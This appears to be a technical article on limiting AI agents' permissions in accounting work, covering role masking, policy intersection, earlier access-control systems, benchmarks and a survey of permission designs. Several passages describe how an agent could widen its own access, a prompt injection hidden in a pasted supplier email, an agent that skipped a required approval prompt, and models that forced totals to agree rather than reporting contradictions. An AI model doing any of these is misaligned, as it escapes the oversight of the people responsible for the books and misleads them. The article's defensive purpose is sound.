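*U*(*u*) no longer appears in the formula. The person's roles determine whether she may start the workflow, but not what the agent may do afterwards. If a clerk without payroll access can start a workflow whose AI user has it, the agent can look up salaries for her, which makes it a confused deputy. Applying a mask later doesn't restore the missing limit, because when a workflow running as an AI user invokes an agent with a mask, the system intersects the mask with the AI user's roles, not the clerk's.

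An administrator can also switch off role masking for the whole system. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* (2026) describes the setting, which is "true" by default. With any other value, agents inherit all the roles of the users who invoke them, a security risk that ServiceNow rates as medium. ServiceNow also tells administrators to make sure the setting exists, and lists a fallback value of "false", which presumably applies when the setting is missing. If so, this is the reverse of default deny, because a missing setting would give each agent all its user's roles. Ana's agent could then reconcile, though it still couldn't do anything that Ana can't.

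ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* (2026) explains how several departments can share an agent. The agent comes with a minimal list of roles, and each department adds the ones it needs as separate records, without changing the other departments' entries. However, the roles appear to end up in a single list that belongs to the agent. If the sales department added a role that Ana also holds, the agent could use that role when working for her, even if nobody in accounting wanted it to.

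### Intersecting roles instead of permissions

Because a mask works on whole roles, no mask built from the Accountant and Auditor roles can limit Ana's agent to reading invoices, which is all the company wants it to do. Both roles include permission to read invoices, but a mask that lists Accountant also lets the agent reconcile, and one that lists only Auditor leaves it with no permissions, because Ana isn't an auditor.

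The mathematics shows where the permission gets lost. Let *R* be the user's roles, *M* the roles on the mask, and perms(*X*) all the permissions that the roles in *X* contain. Then

perms(*R* ∩ *M*) ⊆ perms(*R*) ∩ perms(*M*)

Role masking computes the left-hand side, and comparing individual permissions computes the right. Any permission on the left comes from a role that is in both *R* and *M*, so it must also be on the right. A permission can be on the right but not the left if the user and the mask get it from different roles. For Ana and a mask that lists Auditor, the left-hand side is empty and the right-hand side is {read closed, read open}.

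A mask is an allow list of roles, so it doesn't block permissions that are later added to those roles, as an allow list of operations would. When the company adds "write off debt" to the Accountant role, every agent with Accountant on its mask can write off debts for the accountants who use it. The administrator who changed the role may not know that any masks include it.

One repair is to divide the Accountant role into a small role for each operation, such as Invoice Reader, Entry Drafter, Entry Poster and Reconciler, and list only Invoice Reader on the mask. Four small roles are enough to express all 16 combinations of the four operations. The company does not have to assign all four to every accountant. In the role hierarchies that Sandhu and colleagues describe, a senior role inherits the permissions of its junior roles, and a user may open a session with any role junior to her own.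 Ana could keep her single assignment as Accountant while her agent ran as Invoice Reader. This works only if the mask treats inherited roles as hers and the company puts "write off debt" into a new small role, not into one that agents already use.

The other fix is to leave the roles alone and check each permission. The policy layer confirms that Ana may read the invoice through her role as Accountant, then checks whether her agent policy and the ceiling include the same permission. It doesn't matter which role the permission came from. This is the rule at the start of this section, and it can also include conditions such as the invoice's period or amount, which would otherwise require still more roles. The drawback is that the layer needs a record of which permission every tool call requires. A role mask doesn't need one, because the systems behind the tools continue to check roles.

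### Earlier systems that gave a program less than its user

The idea of running a program with only part of a person's authority is much older than language models. In 1993, Abadi and colleagues published a logic for deciding whose requests a computer should obey. In its notation, *A* as *R* is a person or machine *A* acting in a role *R* to have less power. A system manager might work as a normal user most of the time to avoid damaging mistakes, or a machine might adopt a weak role before running untrusted software.

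The paper writes *A* ⇒ *B* when *A* is at least as powerful as *B*, so that a server which obeys a request from *B* would also obey it from *A*. It then makes an assumption about roles, which holds for every *A*:

*A* ⇒ (*A* as *R*)

Ana acting in a role can therefore do nothing that Ana could not do herself. Because the assumption holds for every *A*, it also holds for "*A* as *R*", which gives

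(*A* as *R*) ⇒ (*A* as *R* as *R′*)

Adding a second role can only reduce Ana's permissions further. These are the same guarantees the intersection rule provides, but the logic has no separate policy set to intersect. The limits come from the ACLs, which can list "Ana as Invoice Reader" for some operations and plain "Ana" for the rest. A program running in the weaker role cannot regain Ana's full permissions on its own. Abadi and colleagues add that another process may keep her original credentials and use them when told to. The limits therefore do little to restrict an agent that can reach such a process or the credentials.

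They also considered delegation, in which *B* acts for *A* and the server takes both identities into account. This usually narrows access. For example, a file server might refuse to let a workstation known to be malicious read Ana's files, even when Ana is logged on to it. But they also allowed delegation to widen access. The server might let a machine read a program file that Ana may run but not read, if the machine is trusted to run the file without showing it to her. The machine then has a right that its user lacks, so keeping an agent within its user's rights is a design choice, not a requirement of access control. That choice is sensible for language models, because an agent that reads a file may well repeat the contents in its answer.

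In the 1996 role-based access control models of Sandhu and colleagues, a session can't have more permissions than its user. The user chooses which roles are active and can change them during the session, so people can use roles to restrain themselves. To restrain an agent, a company has to take that choice away from the agent. The paper also describes using roles alongside two older kinds of access control, one based on security labels and one on permissions set by an object's owner. The system allows an operation only if all three permit it, so the allowed operations are an intersection of three sets, like the one for agents.

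Windows 2000 introduced restricted tokens, which can give a program less access than the person running it. Microsoft's *Restricted Tokens* gives the example of code from an untrusted web page. Windows attaches a token to each running program, with identifiers for the user and her groups. A restricted token can also carry a second list of identifiers. When a program with such a list tries to open a file, Windows checks the file's access control list once with the ordinary identifiers and once with the second list, and allows access only if both checks succeed.

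This solves the problem of the Auditor mask. Suppose Ana's agent runs with a restricted token whose second list contains only the Auditors group. The ACL on the invoice folder gives read access to Accountants and Auditors, so the first check succeeds through Ana's membership in Accountants and the second through Auditors. The ACL on the reconciliation file admits only Accountants, so the second check fails. Windows compares the access the two lists permit rather than the lists themselves, so it computes the right-hand side of the inequality above. Microsoft's *CreateRestrictedToken function (securitybaseapi.h)* also describes an option to apply the second check only to writing, which would let an agent read whatever its user can read but change much less.

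The same page shows that removing an identity from a program can accidentally widen its access. For example, a folder's ACL might admit staff but deny contractors, so Windows refuses a user who belongs to both groups. If a restricted token dropped the contractors group, her program could open a folder that she could not. Windows instead marks the group as "deny-only", so it still counts when a rule refuses access but no longer when a rule grants it. A role mask would need a similar safeguard in a system whose rules deny access by role.

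AWS has the closest match to all three terms of the formula. A program can supply a session policy when it opens a temporary session, and according to AWS the session's permissions are the intersection of that policy and what the underlying identity may do. The policy doesn't affect Ana's other sessions. A company can also set a maximum for all its accounts, which corresponds to the ceiling. A permissions boundary, the kind of limit on Shirley's account, is less suitable for controlling an agent because it restricts the user herself. Putting one on Ana's account would also stop Ana from reconciling.

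There is an exception, however. A file store or other resource can have its own policy granting access to a named identity. Let *I* be the permissions from the identity's own policies, *S* the session policy and *G* the grant from the resource. If the grant names the underlying user or role, the session policy limits everything:

(*I* ∩ *S*) ∪ (*G* ∩ *S*) = (*I* ∪ *G*) ∩ *S*

If the grant names the session itself, the result is (*I* ∩ *S*) ∪ *G*. The session policy doesn't limit *G*, so adding a layer no longer guarantees a narrower result.

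Permissions boundaries have a similar gap. In an example in AWS's manual, a user named Nikhil has a boundary that doesn't mention stored passwords and other secrets. He can still read a particular secret if the policy on that secret allows him to, because omitting a permission from the boundary (an implicit deny) doesn't block that policy's grant. The boundary explicitly forbids him to use the folder that holds the company's logs, so he can't use it even if the folder's own policy allows him to. An administrator who sets a boundary for an agent should therefore explicitly forbid the most dangerous operations, because leaving them off the allow list doesn't always block them.

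An agent could also escape the intersection if it could change the permission sets. In the same example, an administrator named María lets a colleague, Zhang, create user accounts. Zhang's own boundary contains no S3 operations, but he can create a user who has access to S3, and AWS acknowledges that María is in effect trusting him with that access. She forbids him to edit the boundaries or remove them from any account. An agent policy needs the same protection, because an agent that can create accounts or edit policies may be able to gain permissions that its own policy withholds.

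## Separating the operations an agent may perform: reading invoices and reconciling accounts

The intersection rule compares permissions, so it can separate two operations only if the company's systems give each its own permission. If an accounting system has one "edit the ledger" permission that covers drafting, posting and reconciling, no policy built on it can let Ben's agent draft an entry without also letting it reconcile. Writing an agent policy therefore starts with a list of operations.

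### Eight accounting operations

The list below is typical, though accounting systems differ. Ana and Ben may perform the first six operations (suggesting a match counts as part of reconciling). Only the finance director may approve payments and close periods.

| Operation | What changes in the books | Who relies on it | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice from a closed period | Nothing | Whoever asked the question | Nothing to undo, unless the agent passes the information on |
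| Read an invoice from an open period | Nothing | Whoever asked, who may take a provisional figure as final | As above |
| Suggest a match | Nothing | The accountant who reconciles | Yes, by ignoring it |
| Draft an entry | A draft appears, but balances stay the same | The accountant who posts it | Yes, by deleting it |
| Post an entry | Account balances change | Managers and anyone else who uses the accounts | Yes, with a second entry that reverses the first |
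| Reconcile | Entries become "settled" and leave the list of open items | Whoever chases unpaid bills, and the auditors | Yes, if someone notices the mistake |
| Approve a payment | Money leaves the bank and the debt to the supplier falls | The supplier and the bank | Often only if the recipient returns the money |
| Close a period | The month accepts no more entries | Managers, lenders and the tax authority | Yes, but others may already have used the figures |

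Reading and reconciling differ most in what happens after a mistake. If Ana's agent misreads an invoice, Ana gets a wrong answer, which she can check by opening the invoice herself. If the agent wrongly marks an entry as settled, the entry disappears from the list where her colleagues would look for problems. Reversing this may take one click, but somebody first has to suspect an error.

Reconciling is also supposed to catch errors in the other operations. If Ben records a payment as 1,400 and the bank statement shows 4,100, whoever reconciles the account should notice the difference. Reconciliation can also catch a wrong amount posted by an agent, but if an agent reconciles wrongly, the next check may be the annual audit.

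Agents' mistakes can stay hidden for a long time in other kinds of work too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by programming agents, in which the first error typically came early but its symptoms appeared much later. The paper also notes that when software restores an agent to an earlier saved state, this doesn't undo a payment the agent has already made, and the restored agent may make it again.

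The case for keeping Ana's agent away from open periods is weaker. Suppliers and accountants may still correct or cancel invoices from the current month, so a total the agent reports on Tuesday could be out of date by Friday. A company could reasonably accept that risk. It might also set different limits for other records. For example, it might be more willing to let an agent reconcile petty cash than read the payroll, because the agent could disclose what it reads.

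Closing a period also affects agents' access. Once the director closes September, Ana's agent can read September's invoices. An agent that could close periods could therefore extend its own access.

An agent that only suggests matches does the tedious search for matching entries but leaves a person to decide whether to mark them as settled. Product descriptions don't always distinguish these two steps. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists a finance agent that automatically matches invoices between companies in the same group, "eliminating manual reconciliation effort", and proposes ways to resolve discrepancies. A company considering such an agent would need to find out whether it marks the invoices as settled or leaves that to a person.

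### Policies for Ana's and Ben's agents

The policy for Ana's agent needs only one rule that allows anything:

```
POLICY for the agent working for Ana

  allow read_invoice
    if  the invoice's period is closed

  refuse everything else
```

Ben's agent may also save entries, under four conditions:

```
POLICY for the agent working for Ben

  allow read_invoice
    if  the invoice's period is closed

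  allow save_entry
    if  the entry's period is open
    and the entry's amount is at most 5,000
    and the entry is new, or is a draft that this agent wrote
    and the entry's new state is "draft"

  refuse everything else
```

Accountants often record a cost before the bill arrives, which they call an accrual, so Ben's agent can draft entries even for a month whose invoices it can't read. For example, it can read the electricity bills for July and August, estimate the cost for October and draft an entry for Ben to check.

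The condition on the entry's existing state prevents the agent from saving a posted entry as a draft, which would remove the amount from the ledger.

Suppose August is closed and October is open. The table compares these policies with a simpler scheme in which Ana's agent has read access and Ben's has read and write access.

| Request | Policies above | Read/write scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent reads INV-2207, from August | Allow | Allow |
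| Ana's agent reads INV-2391, from October | Refuse, because the period is open | Allow |
| Ben's agent saves an October entry for 1,800 as a draft | Allow | Allow |
| Ben's agent saves the same entry as posted | Refuse, because the new state isn't "draft" | Allow |

The read/write scheme gets the second and fourth requests wrong. The mistake on the fourth is more serious because it would change the company's accounts before anyone had looked at the entry. Taking away write access, or leaving `save_entry` off the agent's list of tools, would stop the agent from drafting entries as well as posting them.

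The policy layer has to look up the period and the existing state in the accounting system rather than accept them from the agent, which might supply the wrong ones by mistake or because of a prompt injection. ZTAC, a system in the survey by Zhou and Zhang, works out which object a request will reach before deciding whether to allow it, then checks that the operation reaches that object. The second check would matter if, for instance, a file name pointed to one invoice when the layer made its decision and to another when the tool opened the file.

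The limit on amounts would stop Ben's agent from drafting an entry for 18,000 after adding a zero to 1,800. But it applies to each entry separately, so the agent could still record 18,000 as four entries of 4,500. To prevent this, the layer would need to keep a running total. Some research systems already do something similar. Bounded Agents, for example, tracks an agent's history and budgets during a session. A running total is less necessary while Ben reviews every draft.

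### Tools and permissions that cover too much

Suppose the company gives Ana's agent a tool called `run_query`, which accepts any command in SQL, the usual language for databases. The agent could use it to read one invoice or to mark every entry in the ledger as settled. The policy layer would have to analyse each command to tell these apart, and a mistake in the analysis could let a forbidden change through. A safer option is to run the tool through a database account that can see only closed invoices and can't change anything. Tools that run any command on a cloud service, or any program, create the same problem.

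*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) studied an agent of this kind, which wrote and ran its own code to operate a live enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the software that holds a company's finance, personnel and supply records. According to the paper, the ERP software had some built-in validation rules but left most of the business logic to the agent. If a company allows only people to post entries but the software doesn't enforce that rule, it may accept an entry that an agent posts.

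However, removing general tools makes an agent less useful. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave agents 91 tools for accounting work, including one that runs code. In one task, an agent used that tool to scan a law firm's ledger for bills that might be in the wrong account. This would take much longer with a tool that opens one bill at a time.

Even separating reads from writes can be hard, because some reads have side effects. Opening an invoice may mark it as seen and remove it from a colleague's list of new invoices. In some databases, a command that begins with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading data, can call a stored function that changes data. A read-only label on a tool is therefore useful only if whoever wrote it checked what the tool does.

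Permissions can also be too broad. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) gives the example of a customer support agent that has `billing:write` because it is the only billing permission available. The agent's job is to give small goodwill refunds, but it could also refund a $10,000 order, change any customer's payment method or cancel any subscription.

Auth0, which sells sign-in and authorisation software, suggests thinking in terms of narrower abilities, such as issuing refunds under $50. It doesn't recommend creating a separate named permission for every limit, because there would soon be too many of them. In its example, the company instead stores a limit of 50 with the agent's right to refund an order. When the agent tries to refund 75, the software tests the condition

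refund amount ≤ agent's limit

and refuses, because 75 is more than 50. The agent can't get around this by sending a higher limit with its request, because the stored value takes precedence. The software that makes the check still has to supply the true refund amount, or the agent could pass the check with one figure and pay another.

### AC4A

Enforcing a policy like Ben's requires a reliable way to work out which permission each tool call needs. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each application supplies a function that does this. A permission consists of a resource and an action. Resources form a tree, so permission to read the calendar for 2026 includes permission to read every month and day in it. Each application chooses its own actions, such as read, write and create.

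AC4A intercepts each call an agent makes and passes the operation's name and inputs to the application's function. For a request to see calendar events from 1 to 31 January 2024, the function returns "January 2024, read". An accounting system could similarly turn a call from Ana's agent to open INV-2207 into "closed periods, August, INV-2207, read". Permission to read everything under "closed periods" would then be enough to allow the call.

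AC4A next compares what the call needs with what the agent has. It takes the set *N* of resources the call needs and goes through the agent's permissions for the same action. For each permission *h*, it keeps only what *h* doesn't cover:

*N* ← ⋃ { difference(*n*, *h*) : *n* ∈ *N* }

AC4A allows the call only if *N* is empty at the end. If an agent requests January and February but may only read January, February remains in *N* and AC4A refuses the call. The application also supplies the difference function, because AC4A has no built-in definition of a month or an invoice.

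AC4A attaches the rule about closed periods to the invoices, so it applies whichever tool the agent uses. It also applies when the agent works through a web browser, where AC4A covers up the parts of a page the agent may not use. Some other systems attach limits to each tool separately, so a company using one would have to repeat the rule for every tool that can open invoices, including search and export tools.

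Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A in two demonstrations, using GPT-5.4-mini. In the first, an agent with no permissions could not see the history of a tic-tac-toe game. With read permission, it could see the history but not delete anything. The second was a flight-booking task that used Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent that could read the calendar for June could not read July or add an event in June. It could search for flights, but could not book one or read the user's credit card until the user gave permission for each.

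These are worked examples, and the paper doesn't report an error rate or how many tasks agents completed. The researchers also triggered the forbidden requests deliberately. The demonstrations therefore show that the design can work with real applications, but give little evidence of how well it would work in a company with thousands of operations.

AC4A relies on functions that translate calls into permissions, and Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining them the most significant practical limitation. AC4A can't tell when a function is wrong, and errors could easily occur. The paper's sample calendar function classifies operations by words in their names, such as "add" for creating and "edit" for writing, and treats anything else as a read, so an operation called `delete_event` would count as a read. On web pages, AC4A also leaves any element visible if nobody has mapped it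 to a permission, rather than hiding it by default.

AC4A could express the policy for Ana's agent and most of the policy for Ben's. The limit of 5,000 would be harder to express because AC4A can't yet compare amounts, so an application would have to define "entries up to 5,000" as a separate type of resource. Sharma and Grossman plan to add such comparisons.

### Segregation of duties

Accountants divided work this way long before they had agents. They call it segregation of duties, which means arranging work so that one employee checks what another has done. According to the Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2025), ideally no single employee should be able to authorise a transaction, record it in the books and take custody of what results from it. The office says different people should sign cheques and reconcile bank accounts, so that nobody can commit an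 irregularity and then cover it up.

Organisations differ in which duties they separate. Iowa State University's *Segregation of Duties* groups accounting with reconciling and separates both from custody of money and other assets. The *Segregation of Duties Handbook*, written for local governments, gives an example in which one employee records transactions and another reconciles them. Ana and Ben post entries and reconcile but don't handle payments, so their role fits Iowa State's grouping but not the handbook's example. When an organisation can't fully separate duties, the University of Missouri System requires other safeguards, such as frequent, detailed reviews by a supervisor.

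Under Iowa State's policy, nobody should be in a position to initiate, approve and review the same action. An entry that Ben's agent drafts should count as Ben's own draft, because the agent works on his instructions and can't be held to account. If the company lets Ben draft and post an entry by himself, as it does here, he may also post his agent's drafts. His review might catch the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect against fraud by Ben. If the company requires two people, someone other than Ben has to post the entry.

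Accounting software could easily misapply the two-person rule by comparing the account that drafted an entry with the account that posts it. If Ben's agent has its own account, the accounts would differ and the software would let Ben approve his own work. The software should instead compare the person posting the entry with the person the agent was working for. The University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)* applies the principle to groups of employees as well as individuals, and it makes sense to treat Ben and his agents as one such group.

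COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting, finance and auditing associations, extended its internal control advice to language models in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). It recommends that the people who can configure an AI system not be the ones who approve its outputs, according to Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on applying internal controls to AI*. Ben therefore wouldn't set the limit of 5,000 on the agent's drafts that he reviews. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises companies to base the amount of human review on the risk of each use, including how far the AI's output drives decisions or automated processes. A draft that waits for Ben's review would need less control than an entry that takes effect immediately.

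### Tests of models on bookkeeping

Ben's review matters more if his agent is often wrong. In 2025, the research company Penrose tested models on a year of accounts from a real software business. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that the best models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of a human accountant's after the first month, but the models did worse as the year went on.

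Newer results vary with the difficulty of the tasks. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tested 19 models on 101 kinds of accounting work in 2026. The best model was 77.3 per cent accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. In a later round, no model exceeded 85 per cent (DualEntry, 2026). ERP News reports accuracy above 90 per cent for classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but significantly lower accuracy for complex work such as closing the books for the month.

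Benchek and colleagues created 160 harder tasks at ten fictional companies, with help from 42 accounting experts working for Mercor, which tests AI models, and Ramp, a finance software company. Each task had a list of things a correct answer should contain, with 13.7 items on average. An agent had to find the relevant documents among the company's files and could not ask questions. Nine models attempted every task eight times.

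The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 per cent of the criteria. Muse Spark 1.1 got at least one of eight attempts fully correct on 21.5 per cent of tasks, more than any other model, but no model got all eight right on more than 2.6 per cent. These figures probably understate how well models do ordinary bookkeeping, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which three leading models had scored poorly.

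Seven of the nine models scored higher on reconciliation than on data entry. Claude Fable 5 met 59.4 per cent of the criteria for reconciliation and 58.6 per cent for data entry. Scores on different tasks are only roughly comparable, and in the reconciliation tasks agents mostly had to find and explain differences. But the test gives no reason to trust an agent's drafts more than its reconciliations. Drafts can be allowed because a person has to post them before they take effect.

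In the test, Claude Fable 5 wrongly treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. If a policy had let the agent draft the entry but not post it, an accountant could have asked for the donor's letter first.

The limit on amounts in Ben's policy may not catch the most common mistakes. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), a test on accounting for crypto-assets, found entries in the wrong account in 2,328 of 4,248 attempts and wrong amounts in 198. A company could add a list of accounts that Ben's agent may use. In *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash made more errors in arithmetic (202) than in choosing accounts (85). *FinBalance* gave the model a list of permitted accounts, which may explain part of the difference.

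FinBalance gives models invoices, contracts, bank statements and other documents from a fictional business. The model has to write the journal entries, cite the documents that support them and produce a balance sheet. In 230 of the 710 cases, the documents contradict one another, and the model should report the contradiction instead of producing accounts. The best of six models, GPT-5, got the balance sheet exactly right in 46 per cent of the cases without contradictions.

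In a smaller set of cases, Tumpati and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents in 52 per cent of the entries for which it chose the right accounts and amount. Stronger instructions to cite carefully reduced this share by only 1.4 percentage points. If Ben checks a draft by opening the invoice it cites, he may reject a correct entry or have to search for the right invoice himself.

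In another of their experiments, software calculated the balance sheet implied by a model's entries, reported where the totals differed, and gave the model one chance to revise its answer. Three models produced correct balance sheets 30 to 33 percentage points more often, but became worse at identifying contradictions in the documents. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of identifying them fell by 52 points, though this is only 12 of the 23 contradictory cases in the smaller set. The other two models' falls were 3 and 4 cases. Tumpati and colleagues think that reporting the differences pushed the models towards making the figures agree when they should have flagged the contradictions. An agent that did this while reconciling could mark an account as settled when somebody needed to investigate it.

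## Who decides what each user's agent may do

The policies for Ana's and Ben's agents differ in one operation, drafting entries. Somebody has to decide on that difference, write it down and change it when the accountants' work changes. A company could avoid most of this work by using one policy for everyone, or one for each role.

### Policies for a product, a role or a single user

A product-wide policy takes the least effort, because the maker of an agent writes it once for all customers. It suits rules that few people would want to change, such as a ban on emailing passwords. The passport rule in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, the survey by Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner, is less suitable for everyone. It is too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency instead of an airline, and too lenient for someone who never wants an agent to send passport details.

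A policy for each role is more precise, but often still too generous. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent every tool its role might need, whatever task it is doing. Noyan would treat the role's permissions as an upper limit and narrow them for each task. A single policy for accountants must also either let both Ana's and Ben's agents write drafts or forbid both. Ben has time to check his agent's drafts, but Ana spends her days answering auditors' questions and would let drafts pile up.

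Per-user policies solve this, but they take more work to review. A company with 60 accountants would have 60 policies instead of one, and a manager who reviewed each of them every quarter would have 240 reviews a year. She probably wouldn't read them all carefully. Writing a default for the role and recording only the exceptions would take less work. If the default lets accountants' agents read closed invoices, Ana needs no policy of her own, and Ben's only adds his permission to draft. The manager then reviews the default and the exceptions, but a mistake in the default would affect every accountant's agent.

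### Who may tighten or loosen a policy

At Ana and Ben's company, the organisation's ceiling lets agents draft entries but not post or reconcile. Ben can restrict his own agent further, as much as he likes. For example, he can switch drafting off while he is on holiday, or lower the limit on his agent's entries from 5,000 to 1,000. He can't raise the limit to 10,000 or let the agent post. The agent can't change any of these settings, even if Ben asks it to.

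Allowed operations combine by intersection, but some bans cover combinations of operations, and these have to add up instead. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a scope *S* as permitted resources *R*, permitted actions *A*, permitted classes of data *D*, and pairs of actions *X* that an agent may not combine. Two scopes then give:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

Suppose the company forbids agents from combining reading payroll records with sending email, and Ben forbids his agent from combining reading invoices with sending email. The union of the two lists keeps both bans, while their intersection would be empty and drop both. With a union, whoever comes later in the chain can add restrictions but not remove them.

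Users should not have the final say over their agent's permissions, because the ceiling on those permissions mostly protects other people. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent, which deals with many people who want different things. If each customer's wishes determined its permissions, a malicious customer could use it against the others. Similarly, a bad reconciliation of the company's ledger would hurt the company and its suppliers more than it would hurt Ana. Within the ceiling, though, Ana should decide, because she knows her own work better than the security department does.

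### A survey of 21 proposed systems

Michael and Roesner looked for systems that apply different policies to different users. From April to early June 2026, they collected 30 candidates by starting with influential papers and following the citations. They excluded nine because they dealt with language models without tools, had only product-wide policies or described no concrete system. Of the remaining 21, eight were peer-reviewed, 12 were preprints and one was an open-source program without a paper. Michael did most of the classification.

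They sorted the systems by how users specify a policy, how the software turns it into internal rules, and how it enforces those rules. The table gives a count for each way of specifying a policy in their classification, and adds what each would mean for Ben.

| What the user provides | Systems | What Ben would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language instructions | 6 | Write "prepare entries but never post them" |
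| A choice from fixed options | 5 | Choose "always", "once" or "never" for drafting |
| No policy at all | 5 | Ask for a draft and let the system infer the rest |
| Security labels | 3 | Mark his request or certain data as private |
| Rules in a set format | 2 | Name an operation and its conditions |
| Any program code | 1 | Write a program that checks each entry |

The numbers add up to 22 because AC4A, the system that translates tool calls into permissions, accepts both plain language and fixed options.

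Nine systems can use the policy exactly as the user gave it. In seven, a model can predict the policy from the user's request, earlier choices or other context. In four, a model can translate the user's instructions into a policy, and two others do this with ordinary software. To enforce the policy, twelve systems check the agent's actions without a model. Others have a model judge the actions or write the code that judges them, and one relies on the agent to comply.

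Michael and Roesner found three recurring aims among designers: to spare users effort, to write policies in a formal language with precise rules, and to enforce them deterministically, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Twelve systems are designed to require little effort from users, eleven have some formal basis, and twelve enforce policies deterministically. They conclude that no system fully achieves all three aims.

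That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the survey's own lists, which place one system, FORGE, under all three aims. Users write FORGE's policies in plain language, a model translates them into formal rules, and ordinary software enforces the rules. The translation may be the weak point, since a formal rule guarantees little if the model misread the instruction. The survey instead names AC4A and another system, PRUDENTIA, as coming closest. PRUDENTIA requires users to make too many decisions. AC4A lacks a precise formal definition, and the survey doesn't count its enforcement as deterministic because it relies on functions from outside developers, which may use a model.

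A less disputable gap is that only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. If Ben changed teams mid-session, he might have to end the session to withdraw his agent's permission to draft.

### Permission settings in commercial agents

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a web browser. They used new accounts, granted each agent a few permissions where they could, and gave it tasks under every available setting. Then they withdrew the permissions and tried the tasks again.

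Most of the products relied on asking the user. In its chat mode, ChatGPT requested approval for every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. The agent mode had no permission settings and used Gmail freely, although ChatGPT otherwise needed permission for that.

Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking even with "Needs approval" selected, and the browser's log marked the request as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. They think a model was reviewing some requests in the user's place, which the user could prevent only by blocking the tool. A draft email does little harm, but a company that relied on "Needs approval" to keep a person involved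 in its bookkeeping would want to know that the setting has exceptions.

Codex had a visible switch for model review, off by default, which applied to every tool in the session. Michael and Roesner found no way within the Claude Cowork app to withdraw its access to a folder once it had been granted, and an old session still had that access when they reopened it. The products change often and their makers keep the code private, so these are observations of particular versions. They still show that a settings page is not reliable evidence of what an agent can do. An administrator should set a permission to "Blocked" or withdraw it, then test the change by asking the agent to use that permission.

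### Policies that people write or describe

An administrator who writes a policy by hand can specify exactly what an agent may do, if she knows how. Ana's policy is a single rule, but Ben's has four conditions on saving entries. If the administrator forgot the one about the entry's existing state, Ben's agent could turn posted entries back into drafts. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) point out in *MiniScope* that correct policies require expertise, that rules written in advance often fail to fit changing tasks, and that people who configure their own agents often grant too many permissions for convenience.

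A model can translate ordinary language into rules, so people don't have to learn a policy language. For example, a manager might write that Ben's agent "may prepare entries for recent months but must not make them final". But "recent months" could mean the periods that are still open or the last 90 days, and the rules may use the wrong one. An administrator who reads the rules and tries them on a few sample requests will probably catch such a mistake before it matters.

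Nobody has that opportunity when a model derives a new policy from each request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses one such system, PAuth, and warns that a request can be ambiguous and that a manipulated one may obtain broader permissions than the user intended. Ben could cause this by pasting a supplier's email into his request without noticing that it contains an instruction to settle all open invoices. The instruction would look to the model like part of Ben's task. The ceiling would still stop the agent from reconciling, but the new policy could permit anything the ceiling allows.

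### What people choose when an agent asks

In another method, familiar from phone apps, the software asks for a permission and the user chooses an answer. MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues' permission system, offers "Always allow", "Allow this session", "Allow once" and "Don't allow". These options are simple enough for anybody to use, but they can't express a limit of 5,000 on an entry. The quality of the policy also depends on the answers, which people often give while thinking about something else.

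In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 participants in the United States to imagine that they were training a personal assistant. The participants answered 20 questions about which data it could share with tools for tasks such as booking travel and banking. They could choose to share always or never, or decide only for this occasion and be asked again. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need, and every question came with a warning that the assistant might collect the wrong data.

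Of the participants, 95.1 per cent chose "always share" at least once. All but 3.0 per cent shared data that the task didn't need, and 90 per cent did so in at least 15.4 per cent of the requests they saw. Some of this was misunderstanding. Participants who wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary shared it 78 per cent of the time, but they still shared data 38 per cent of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary.

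People were more careful with financial data. They chose "always share" for 22.2 per cent of it, the lowest rate among eight subjects, compared with 55.6 per cent for entertainment. At least once, 91.1 per cent of participants withheld data that a task required, so a real assistant would sometimes have failed.

The study put no real data at risk and covered sharing information, not operations such as posting an entry. An accountant might take more care with her employer's ledger because she could lose her job, or less because the money isn't hers. The study is therefore better evidence that people misjudge what a task needs than of how often Ana would do so at work.

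There is less evidence from real use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a March 2026 report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users had approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them after seeing too many, although people often take it as a sign of that. If almost all the requests were sensible, users were right to approve almost all of them. The share of harmful requests that users approve would be a better measure, but it can't be worked out from the 93 per cent figure.

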